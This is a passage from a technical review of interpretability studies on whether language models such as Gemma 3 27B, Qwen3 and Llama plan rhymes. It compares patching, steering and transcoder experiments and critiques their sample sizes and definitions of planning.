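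*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a similar shift outside rhyme, for names and the descriptions that belong to them. Restoring the original hidden states of the names recovered 90% of the correct behaviour at layer 15, 17% at layer 20 and none at layer 24. Restoring the states of the marker tokens, which take in information from the names, had no effect before layer 13, because the markers then took in information from the wrong names again.

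*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simpler example. The model reads that a linguist will see a student and must complete a passive version of that sentence with "linguist". In three language models, the position where patching worked shifted from the subject in the early layers to the final token in the late ones. The model only has to repeat a noun, so the shift can't be evidence of planning.

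Gemma 3 27B stands out for where it moves the information. In the sentence about the linguist, the information moves to the token where the model needs it, but in the couplet it moves to the newline, several words before the model has to rhyme. That early move is compatible with planning, but the model could also be storing a summary of each line at its end. A line break is a convenient place for such a summary in any kind of text, and the summary would naturally include the cue word.

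The same shift appeared when Ma and Rui used steering vectors. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of steering at the cue word again fell sharply near layer 30, while the effect at the newline rose to between 85% and 95% across layers 30 to 40. These rates are higher than the 63% from patching, perhaps because Ma and Rui made the vector one and a half times as long as the average difference between rhyme families, whereas a patch inserts a model state unchanged. The test prompts also differed.

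In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering had an effect only at the cue word, where it worked in every layer the researchers tried. The words of the second line must therefore get the rhyme directly from the cue word, even in late layers. This fits the circuit Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen3 models they studied. Features that mark the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, and rhyme features there activate similar ones in the second line. Such a model can be steered to a new rhyme even if it has stored nothing at the newline for later.

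### How the rhyme reaches the newline

Attention in each layer consists of many heads, units that work in parallel and each choose for themselves what to bring over from earlier positions. Ma and Rui looked for the heads in Gemma 3 27B that move the rhyme from the cue word to the newline. They used path patching, which changes only one route through the network, in two stages:

1. They ran the model on the "fright" prompt with the cue word's hidden state replaced by the one for "fear", and recorded what each candidate head wrote at the newline.
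2. They ran the unaltered "fright" prompt again and replaced only the outputs of selected heads at the newline with the recorded ones.

In the second run, the cue word is still "fright", so any information the model takes directly from that word is still about "fright". Information about "fear" enters only through the selected heads' outputs at the newline. If the line ends in a rhyme for "fear", those heads must be able to carry the rhyme to the newline.

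The researchers ranked the heads by attention weight and tested sets of increasing size. The top five, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui reached by patching the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads redirected no lines, and neither did a control set based on the comma before the newline. The same approach applied to the feed-forward networks at the newline also redirected none. The position of the five heads makes sense, since they write to the newline just before patches there become most effective.

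The number five is less reliable. Sets of five to nine heads gave rates between 44% and 57%, a set of ten gave 47%, and a set of 15 gave 32%. Every added head also carries output from the run with "fear", so larger sets should work at least as well. Some heads may interfere with one another, or the decline may partly reflect the small number of prompts. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the 90% is uncertain too, with a confidence interval that extends past 100%.

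### How much do five prompt pairs show?

Any large disturbance might spoil the original rhyme, so Ma and Rui ran two controls, replacing the hidden state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about sunny weather and singing birds. Neither control produced the other prompt's rhyme more than occasionally. On the prompt with "fright" and "fear", patching in the other prompt's hidden state at the best layer redirected 90% of lines in Qwen3 32B and 96% in Gemma 3 27B.

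The published controls, however, test the cue word and not the newline, where the surprising result is. Other evidence partly fills this gap. A random disturbance at the newline would be unlikely to make a model rhyme with a word that isn't in its prompt. Patching the comma immediately before the newline had almost no effect in Gemma 3 27B, so the effect seems specific to the newline.

Tokenization may help explain the difference between model families. Gemma's tokenizer treats the comma and the line break as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also have a separate newline token and show no effect there.

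The more serious limit is that there are only five pairs of prompts. Twenty lines that continue the same prompt have a lot in common, but the interval for the 67% result, 57% to 75%, treats them as independent. The interval for the single-layer peak accounts for the grouping and is wider, but one unusual pair would still make up a fifth of the data. The ten cue words also all have one syllable, and most name an emotion.

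The five successful lines that Ma and Rui print as examples all come from patches at the cue word, in layers 0 to 10. One patch changes "bliss" to "joy" and produces "until they all became a toy", which has the right rhyme but hardly makes sense. Readers can't tell from these examples whether lines redirected from the newline are any better.

The steering results best address doubts about the sample. They cover ten rhyme families, with 20 new prompts each, and show the same shift at about the same layer. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the newline can control the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, although the exact percentages could easily change with other couplets.

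### How the second line gets the rhyme

Maar and colleagues had already found that all 23 models they tested responded to steering at the cue word, usually in the lower layers. Some also responded at the newline in one or more middle layers, but the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

In those two models, steering at the newline changed the rhyme slightly less often than steering at the cue word, but the lines scored about the same on the paper's other planning measures. If the model prepared its line only at the newline, one might expect lines steered there to lead up to the rhyme better than lines steered at the cue word. The researchers conclude that the two interventions are qualitatively similar.

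A sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B gives separate evidence that the newline has a special role. The feature is for words that rhyme with "night", and the researchers also used it for steering. In a sample of 100 couplets with -ight rhymes, it was typically active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, where the couplet is already complete. If the feature simply stayed active after every -ight word, it would have been active on both newlines. In Llama 3.1 8B, which can't be steered at the newline, a similar feature was no more active on the newline after an -ight word than on words from another rhyme family.

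The researchers then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme into the second line. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at the newline, in layer 27, and examined points around the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the model's predictions. In one example, the first line describes a house of "reddish brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". The unsteered model is more likely to continue with "every trick", while the model steered toward -ain is more likely to continue with "sun and rain".

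Let d be the logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every" at this point. Without steering, d is −2.6, and with steering it is 5.48. The researchers next ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads the outputs they would have had under steering, only at the current token. This raised d to 4.61. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

(d_patched − d_unsteered) / (d_steered − d_unsteered) = (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 0.89

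In three other couplets, the two heads recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. In the last, the researchers steered a line that should rhyme with "height" toward -ing. The heads raised d from −4.94 to −1.07 there, which wasn't enough to reverse the preference.

The two heads, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31, attend only to the cue word and the newline after it. They do this at every token of the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually toward the end. The feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then convert the information from the heads into predictions of specific words.

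This timing could reflect planning across a whole line or only across a short phrase. The rhyme is available from the start of the line, as it would be in a model that plans the whole line. But it has most of its influence late, and in the example the model departs from its usual wording only three words before the end. The analysis covers only four couplets, at points chosen because steering had a large effect there, so it can't show how typical this timing is.

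When the researchers used a question-answering task instead of poetry, the two heads contributed little, and a different head, in layer 39, seemed to be important. The two heads may therefore be part of a mechanism for rhyme rather than a general way of carrying plans.

### Do the two accounts agree?

Ma and Rui's five attention heads carry the rhyme from the cue word to the newline in Gemma 3 27B, while the two that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the cue word and the newline into the second line. Together, these findings suggest a complete route from the cue word to the second line, but neither study traced both parts in one model.

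The studies agree that Gemma 3 27B uses the newline to carry the rhyme, and that smaller Gemma 3 models, Qwen3 and Llama 3 don't do so to any marked extent. Size is unlikely to be the explanation, because Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, shows the effect with fewer parameters than Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, which don't show it. Belonging to the Gemma 2 family isn't enough either, since Jacopin patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B without changing the rhyme. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma 3 27B different.

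The accounts differ on how much the model depends on the newline. Ma and Rui describe a handoff from the cue word to the newline, which then drives the rhyme. Maar and colleagues find that both positions matter. When they blocked attention to both in Gemma 3 27B, the model rhymed badly, but it still rhymed well when they blocked only one. The newline itself must still have been able to attend to the cue word, or the model would have had no access to the rhyme sound when the cue word was blocked. The second lines led up to their rhymes best when the researchers blocked neither position.

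So the newline can redirect the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but the model can still rhyme without it. Both can be true because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains, a component can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa.

An example with invented numbers shows how one mechanism could produce all these results. A head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head in the second line gives the newline a weight of 0.6 and the cue word a weight of 0.4, and the model uses whichever rhyme has more weight.

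- If an experimenter patches the newline, the new rhyme gets 0.6 and wins.
- If the experimenter patches the cue word in an early layer, the newline copies the new rhyme, which then gets the full weight.
- In a late layer, a patch at the cue word changes only 0.4, so the old rhyme wins. This would look like a handoff.
- If the experimenter blocks attention to the newline, all the weight goes to the cue word, and the model still rhymes correctly.

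If the weights were instead 0.1 and 0.9, patching the newline would do nothing, as in the other 13 models. On this account, the models differ in how much they rely on each position, and Gemma 3 27B still uses the cue word. This would also explain why newline steering is somewhat weaker than cue-word steering. Maar and colleagues similarly suggest that some information about the original rhyme flows directly from the cue word, bypassing the steered newline.

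The experiments that alter the newline can't show on their own how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that changing part of a hidden state may activate backup components normally inactive on the task. That warning applies more to steering than to patching a whole state, because a steering vector can produce a state the model would never reach by itself. But a patched run is artificial too, since it combines a newline from one poem with a cue word from another. Ma and Rui accept that the model may read the rhyme from the newline only when someone has inserted it there.

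The late patches at the cue word are more informative on this point because they leave the newline unaltered. When they fail to change the rhyme, the model is following the newline rather than the altered cue word. This suggests that Gemma 3 27B normally relies on the newline, even if it can fall back on the cue word when researchers block the newline.

Neither study shows that the newline in Gemma contains a particular word. Ma and Rui count any word with the right sound as a success, so a stored sound would be enough to explain their 67%. When Maar and colleagues steered at the newline to choose between "night" and "light", they had only partial success, even in Gemma 3 27B. A stricter version of Ma and Rui's test would use two first lines that end in the same word but lead the model to different rhyme words, such as "night" after one and "kite" after the other. Because the cue word's sound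 would be the same in both prompts, the newline would have to contain more than that sound if swapping the newline states also swapped the endings.

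## Does the model write toward the rhyme, or only remember it?

A model can rhyme well just by storing a sound and retrieving it before writing the last word. Backward planning requires that the coming rhyme also influence the words before it. In a paper that also appeared at ICLR 2026, Hanna and Ameisen tested for this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the larger models store the rhyme and use the new one when someone changes it, but that the rhyme mostly doesn't influence the earlier words.

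The study isn't fully independent of the original research. Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. If anything, this makes a mostly negative result more credible. The tools are similar too, except that the transcoders are the ordinary kind, one for each layer. (Jacopin mistakenly describes them as cross-layer transcoders.)

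### A planned noun that changes the word before it

The researchers began with a task in which a planned word has to influence only the word before it. They gave the models 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked which article came next. Just under a quarter of the answers need "an". All five models got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but the two smallest never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model got "an" right in more than 80% of cases.

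In the attribution graph for Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" are already active on "is", and they activate other features that promote "an". When the researchers set such noun features to zero, the models became less likely to write a correct "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

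The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, without the model working backward from the noun to the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through the intermediate "say an" features.

The smaller models fail even when they have the answer. In a second task, the prompt was of the form "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The small models had worked out that one dog remained by the time they had to choose the verb, but they didn't use that number to choose it, and wrote "are" and then "1".

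### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines for the couplets, on 43 topics, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the poems. Each model then wrote its most probable second line. The researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words of the two lines had the same vowel and final consonants.

Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", count as rhymes. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 8B model matched only the vowel, with "A love that time cannot undo", and the 0.6B model ended its line with "sing", which doesn't match the vowel.

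The researchers then took up to 100 correctly rhymed couplets per model and traced backward from the rhyme word. In their main example, the first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and Qwen3 14B continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit works as follows:

1. On "stayed", the model activates features for the rhyme sound and features that mark the end of a line of poetry.
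2. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. About halfway through, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features act as a marker.
4. Attention copies the rhyme-sound features forward. They stay active in the second line until the model writes "laid".
5. End-of-line features become active again, and the model ends the line.

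The model represents the vowel and the final "d" of "-ayed" separately rather than with a single feature, which may help explain why it often gets the vowel right and the consonant wrong.

The model is nearly improvising when it rhymes. It retrieves the rhyme sound, but not a specific word, a few words before the rhyme is due, when it has already written half the line.

The graph alone can't establish the third step, because it treats attention as fixed and so doesn't show why the model looks back. Hanna and Ameisen filled this gap with interventions on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly:

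- They set the end-of-line features on the first line to −5 times their normal values. Every model above 0.6B then rhymed less than 20% of the time, although its text remained fluent.
- They multiplied the "near end of line" features by 5 early in the second line. Except in the smallest model, the rhyme came more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Setting these features to −5 times their values again pushed rhyming below 20% in the models above 0.6B.
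- They found the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most when they suppressed the "near end of line" features, and redirected only those heads' attention away from that position. Rhyming fell far below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 points higher than when they suppressed the features.

The last result suggests that these five heads do an important part of the copying and that the model has other routes as well.

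The patching, steering and probing results for Qwen3 in *Where's the Plan?* all fit this picture. In the Qwen3 models up to 8B, a probe at the newline did not predict the rhyme clearly better than a probe one token later, so these models don't seem to prepare anything special at the line break.

### Steering toward another rhyme

If the copied features determine the rhyme, replacing them should change it. The researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3. They then added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different sound, at 7 times their original strength, and had the model write the second line.

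In the largest models, about 40% of the lines ended in the new rhyme, or up to 60% if vowel-only matches count. The normal rate for a perfect rhyme is about 60%, so the intervention works reasonably well. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the normal rate covers all the first lines, while the researchers steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly.

The method of finding rhyme features probably also lowered the result. The researchers used an automatic rule that accepted a feature only if most of the ten tokens that activate it most strongly were different short fragments, and at least seven began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. They estimate that this rule finds few wrong features but misses a fair number of right ones. Some of the original rhyme may therefore have remained after the −3 suppression, and some of the new one may not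 have been added.

Even so, the experiment meets the condition for forward planning, because a representation in the first line causes the rhyme at the end of the second. Steering that representation also changed the words in between. The researchers measured how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before the two diverged, and compared this with the effect of sampling words at random. Steering made the lines diverge sooner than sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

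The early changes are slightly surprising, because the model supposedly doesn't use the rhyme until the middle of the line. The rhyme features may have some influence before then, or adding any features at seven times their strength may disturb the next few words. Either way, the new words may not suit the new rhyme any better than the old ones did.

### Swapping the lines

Hanna and Ameisen test whether the model writes toward the rhyme by comparing two versions of the second line, the original and the steered one. They remove the last word from each version, place the version after the first line, and let the model finish it while still steering toward the new rhyme. If the model wrote the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should reach that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original.

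The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from the steered line and the original line. Finishing the steered line largely repeats the run that produced it, so the informative result is the one from the original line, which the model had written for a different rhyme.

The researchers also had the models finish both versions without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly every time from the original line and about 60% of the time from the steered line. This gap isn't good evidence that the original words suited the original rhyme better, because the researchers had kept only couplets in which the model rhymed correctly, which guaranteed a rate near 100% for the original line. The 60% rate is more informative because it shows that, in most cases, the words written under steering didn't stop the model from going back to the sound of the first line.

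Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning. They add that the 8B and 14B results are in the direction expected from backward planning, since these models reach the new rhyme somewhat more often from the steered line and return to the original rhyme somewhat less often.

An average over all couplets could hide some planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering works in 40 of 100 couplets. In those 40, the copied sound may be so strong that the model reaches the new rhyme from either line. In the other 60, the model never wrote toward the new rhyme, so neither line leads to it. Both lines then score 40%, even if the steered line suits the new rhyme much better in every couplet where steering worked.

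The swap test can also easily miss backward planning when the target is a whole rhyme family, because one of the family's many words will usually fit the old line. In Anthropic's experiments with "rabbit" suppressed, Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always ended the old, fixed line in "habit". Rewriting the line could hardly improve on that, so the test would detect almost no backward planning. "Green" fitted the fixed line badly, and the model ended on it much more often when it could write the whole line. The test is therefore more likely to detect planning when the new ending fits the old line badly.

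### Preparing a short phrase

Most of the couplet graphs for Qwen3 14B contain only features for sounds. In a small minority, the researchers also found "say X" features, which promote one particular word and become active before the model writes it. In one couplet, a "say night" feature helps produce the whole phrase "in the night". These features often appear where other words have to lead up to the rhyme, so they could be plans for a phrase rather than a whole line.

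To test the "say X" features outside poetry, Hanna and Ameisen used TinyStories, a set of simple stories for young children. They gave the models the first 5 to 15 tokens of a sentence and held the features for a word at 3, 5 or 7 times their original values. Without steering, one story continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" features turned up, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Features for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream".

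The researchers checked whether the target word appeared in each story, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the model had adapted the words before it. The first check was automatic. A Claude model judged coherence, agreeing with the researchers on 80% of a sample, and the researchers judged adaptation by hand. Larger models wrote the target word more often and, when they did so in coherent text, adapted the preceding words more often too. But only 10% of the outputs from Qwen3 14B, the best model, passed all three checks.

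This is a modest kind of backward planning. "In the" often comes before "night" in ordinary text, so a feature that promotes familiar phrases ending in "night" would produce the same result. Hanna and Ameisen think the mechanism may work roughly this way. Such a mechanism would let a model prepare the last two or three words of a line, but not set up a comparison between hunger and an animal early on so that the line can end in "rabbit".

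The result also depends on how strong the steering is. When it was too strong, the models wrote the word where it didn't fit, or wrote only that word.

### Do the two tests disagree?

Maar and colleagues found successful backward planning in all 23 of their models, some of them Qwen3 models. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions. The tests themselves differ more than they seem to, although both remove the last word of a line and have the model write it again:

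| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model see the first line? | No | Yes |
| Is steering on for the last word? | No | Yes |
| What is the result compared with? | Chance, and the rate for unsteered lines | The rate from the original line |
| How is the rhyme changed? | Average difference between rhyme families | Sound features at −3 and 7 times their values |
| Which models? | 23, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 families | Five Qwen3 models |
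| Result | Above chance; steered lines about as good as unsteered ones | Steered line about as good as the original |

Maar and colleagues test whether a line indicates its rhyme when nothing else does, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether a rewritten line further helps a model that already has the rhyme. A line can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

In the couplet about the brick house, Gemma2 9B favours "And stood for years, enduring every trick" without steering, and "enduring sun and rain" when steered toward -ain. Someone who reads only "And stood for years, enduring sun and" will probably guess "rain", so the steered line should do well in the test by Maar and colleagues. But the original line also allows the new rhyme, since "enduring every" can be followed by "pain" or "strain". A steered model could therefore reach -ain from either version, and the swap test would show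 no advantage.

In this example, the preparation consists of the words "sun and". Maar and colleagues remove only the last word, so a line can score well because of the word or two just before the rhyme, even if the rest of the line would suit any ending. In Gemma2 9B, they found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme have most of their influence toward the end of the line. This fits well with the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3, and with their features for short phrases.

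Both sets of results are what we would expect from models that look up the rhyme partway through a line and then sometimes choose the next few words to suit it, so they don't really conflict. Maar and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, both on the circuits and on the weaker planning of small models.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues call backward planning successful if the words before the rhyme make it more likely, and even a slight preference above chance would meet that standard. By that definition, it is fair to call planning widespread. Hanna and Ameisen require those words to fit the ending in a way that the original words did not. Their results give little support to the idea that Qwen3 shapes whole lines around a rhyme, and Maar and colleagues' results don't show that it does.

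A combined experiment could settle how early in the line the model starts preparing for the rhyme. Researchers could take steered lines from Qwen3, hide the first line of each couplet, and remove the last word of the second, then the last two, and so on. An unsteered model would finish each version. If the new rhyme family still came up more often than chance with half the line missing, the model must have begun preparing early. If the advantage disappeared after two or three words were removed, the model planned only the final phrase. Neither study reports such a test.

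### Why might planning appear late?

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that larger models plan more because planning is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to represent a particular word in advance and to prepare for it, and the preparation is different for each task. Knowing that "accountant" needs "an" does not help it write a line that ends in "rabbit". A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways of improving its predictions. It would start with the cases that matter most in ordinary text, where "an" is far more common than a rhyming couplet.

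Their other experiments fit this idea of separate skills. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" has to match the coming noun, no Qwen3 model got "la" right more than 60% of the time, and few features for the planned noun were active. The models did better in Chinese, in which they are generally strong. Chinese puts a measure word, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", between a number and a noun, and the choice depends on the noun. When the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in about 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better. This test used only ten sentences.

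The medium-sized models also seem to have the necessary parts without using them reliably. The 4B and 8B models had many active features for the planned noun when they correctly wrote "an", but far fewer when they failed. The smallest models rarely had any, and the 14B model had many in both cases.

The training method may add to the delay, since in ordinary pretraining the model always continues from the correct text. Reinforcement learning on its own text would make the model continue even from a bad beginning, and Hanna and Ameisen think this could increase the pressure to plan.

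The evidence is mixed on whether later training improves planning. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on their planning measures. In Qwen3, instruction tuning made the models better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the kind of text used in each stage of training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

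The trend with model size also has a possible flaw. Each Qwen3 model has its own transcoders, and if those for the smaller models are worse, they will reveal fewer planning features even if the models plan equally well. Jacopin raises this concern after finding that rhyme steering had a stronger effect in Qwen3 0.6B than in the 1.7B model, although both effects were too small to change the text. The improvement in choosing "an" is the most secure part of the trend because the researchers measured it from the models' output alone, without transcoders, but it involves planning only one word ahead.

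## Do models under three billion parameters plan their rhymes?

The smallest language models are the easiest to study because they run on a single consumer graphics card and several have public dictionaries of features. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a specific rhyme word before it begins the line, but two research projects looked for such a word in small models and didn't find one. Maar and colleagues, however, report implicit planning in models from 1 billion parameters upward. These results can both be true, because a model can carry a rhyme sound forward without representing a specific word.

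### Two criteria for planning

Nainani and colleagues published their tests in August 2025. They wanted a definition of planning that would apply to any model and task. By their definition, a model plans for a later word if a sparse autoencoder feature at an early position meets two criteria.

Future-Token Encoding requires the feature to represent the later word. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector d by the matrix U, which the model uses to turn its last hidden state into token scores, gives one score for every token in the vocabulary:

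s = U d

The feature encodes the later word if that word is among the tokens with the highest scores.

Precursor Influence requires the feature to affect what the model writes on the way to that word. The researchers subtract a multiple of the decoder vector from the hidden state at an early position,

h′ = h − α d

and let the model write the rest of the text again. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears.

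The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to meet this standard, since suppressing them turned "like a starving rabbit" into "a powerful habit".

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as improvisation if it encodes the later word but affects that word only when suppressed immediately before it. If the later word already occurs in the prompt, or if suppression produces nonsense, they label the case "can't say" and leave it out of their counts. They label features that encode no later word "neither".

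It would be impractical to test every feature at every position. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, which makes roughly 42 million combinations for a text of 100 tokens. (Nainani and colleagues give a tenth of that number, apparently by mistake.) They narrow the search in five steps:

1. They find the features that matter for the next token, keeping the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
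2. They keep the features that encode some later word, and group those at the same layer and position that point to the same word. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They suppress each group as a whole, at several strengths, and check for Precursor Influence.
4. For the groups that pass, they search backward for the earliest position where suppression still removes the later word.
5. They suppress the remaining features just before the later word, and label those that matter only there as improvisation.

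### One poem without a plan

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran their pipeline on each token leading up to the rhyme and found no group of features that met both criteria.

They then manually examined the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit". One group was active on sounds such as "et", and another on expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them did not change the words in between. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find something similar in Claude, with sound and meaning coming together at the end of the line. The line also reads as if it were improvised, since "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit.

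However, the result comes from a single poem. Nainani and colleagues say this part of their study covers several rhyming tasks, but they report only the carrot couplet. Anthropic found planned words in only about half of the poems it studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so failing to find a plan in one poem is weak evidence that Gemma never plans.

Nainani and colleagues' pipeline did find planning in this model on programming tasks, so its failure to find a plan for rhymes is not a general failure of the method on this model. They ran it on 60 short tasks that the model had solved and could label 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it was about to write a comma, a feature already promoted the "1" that would later select that element. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and never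 wrote the "1". The base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks, although it showed signs of planning in many of those.

The criteria cover only features that promote a specific later word, so they can miss features that represent a rhyme sound. A feature for the sound "et" whose highest-scoring tokens are fragments such as "et" would fail the test for "habit", even if the model had stored that sound early and used it throughout the line. The result is therefore evidence against a planned word in this couplet, but it does not show whether the model carried the rhyme sound forward.

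### A replication with the effect in a different place

Eight months later, another study of the same model seemed to contradict this result. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported a replication of Anthropic's finding on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to a decision early and no later layer corrects it.

Jacopin searched public cross-layer transcoders for features whose decoder vectors point toward an English word, and used a pronouncing dictionary to group these words into rhyme families, 35 for Gemma and 12 for Llama. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped before the last word. Gemma 2 2B needed a prompt this long, because it produced no rhymes after a single line but rhymed 78% of the time when an opening couplet had set the pattern.

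In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words, injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn, and measured the probability that "around" would come next. The probability was 46% when he injected the feature at the last token and about 5 in 100 million when he injected it anywhere else. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best injection raised the probability of the word "that" to 78%.

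Plotted against position, these results show a single sharp spike, as Anthropic's do, but in a different place. Here the spike is at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, where an injected feature could bias the next word even in a model with no plan. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the injection failed at that point and worked only at the newline.

In July 2026, Jacopin published a revised version that opens with six corrections. The most important is that the intervention works at the final prompt token, and the newline has no causal effect. Jacopin also fixed a programming error that had read the features from the wrong point in the network, which made three rhyme features in Gemma seem active at the final token when their activity there was exactly zero. Suppressing them therefore removed nothing from the model's computation and only pushed the output away from "-out"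 words.

The paper also makes a misleading comparison with Anthropic's results. Jacopin tested 136 pairs of a prompt and an injected word in Gemma 2 2B, and in 95 of them (70%) the word's probability was highest at the final token. Anthropic also reported 70%, but that was the share of 25 poems in which Claude ended its line with the injected word. Jacopin distinguishes the two figures in a footnote but writes in an appendix that the localisation rates match Anthropic's.

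A localisation rate measures where an effect is largest, even when the effect is tiny. The injected word reached a probability of 10% in only 9 of the 136 pairs, and it stayed below one in a million in 98. Most of the pairs counted in Jacopin's 70% would therefore never have changed the text.

### Seven combinations and three claims

Jacopin followed the correction with a broader stress test in September 2026. It covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme family, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Jacopin checked each of the three claims contained in Anthropic's position sweep:

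- **The intervention works at a single position.** This held in all seven combinations. In a larger set of 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected word, 247 showed a detectable effect, and all 247 effects peaked at the final prompt token. Only two of the seven combinations, one with Gemma and one with Llama, reached probabilities high enough to matter for the text.
- **That position is the newline.** This failed in all seven. Injecting the word at a newline left its probability at or near the baseline.
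- **A plan for the rhyme is present at the newline.** Jacopin found no sign of one in any combination.

For the third claim, Jacopin checked every active feature at newlines and at ordinary mid-line words, and counted those that promote words with the coming rhyme. If the newline held a plan, such features should be more common there. In Gemma, they made up 0% of the active features at newlines and 0.28% at ordinary words. In Llama, they made up 1.02% at newlines and 2.06% at ordinary words. In the Qwen3 models, the two shares hardly differed.

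This count used one prompt per combination. It also relies on the words each feature promotes, so it would miss a plan held in features that lead to the rhyme word only indirectly.

### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the experiment with prompts that ended at the newline after the third line, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. As in Anthropic's experiments on whole lines, Jacopin changed the features only at that newline.

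Four setups took part, with one to four prompts each. Jacopin sampled 180 lines per prompt in each of four conditions (no change, suppression only, injection only, and both together), which makes 8,640 lines in total. The table compares the unaltered lines with those written under suppression and injection together:

| Setup | Lines per condition | Open with the injected word | End in the injected rhyme family | End in the poem's own rhyme family |
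|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller transcoder | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 | 220 → 188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger transcoder | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 | 220 → 244 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 | 61 → 70 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 7 → 3 |

In three of the four setups, the intervention had a strong effect, but on a word other than the rhyme word. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the model began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, "around", but then rhymed as it would have without the intervention. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with "about".

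The result is very different from Anthropic's, where injecting "green" at the newline of the carrot couplet made 73% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's lines end in "green". Jacopin calculates that the experiment could have detected a redirect rate of 1.3% with the larger Gemma transcoder, 1.7% in Llama, 5% in Qwen3 and 6.1% with the smaller Gemma transcoder.

These limits are less impressive given how rarely the models rhyme, as the last column of the table shows. Without any intervention, Gemma ended about 31% of its lines in the poem's own rhyme family, Llama 11% and Qwen3 only 4%. If a planned rhyme is no more reliable than the model's ordinary rhyming, even a complete swap would redirect only about that share of lines. The experiment would have detected such a swap in Gemma and Llama, but Qwen3's 4% is below the detection limit, so its row provides almost no evidence about planning.

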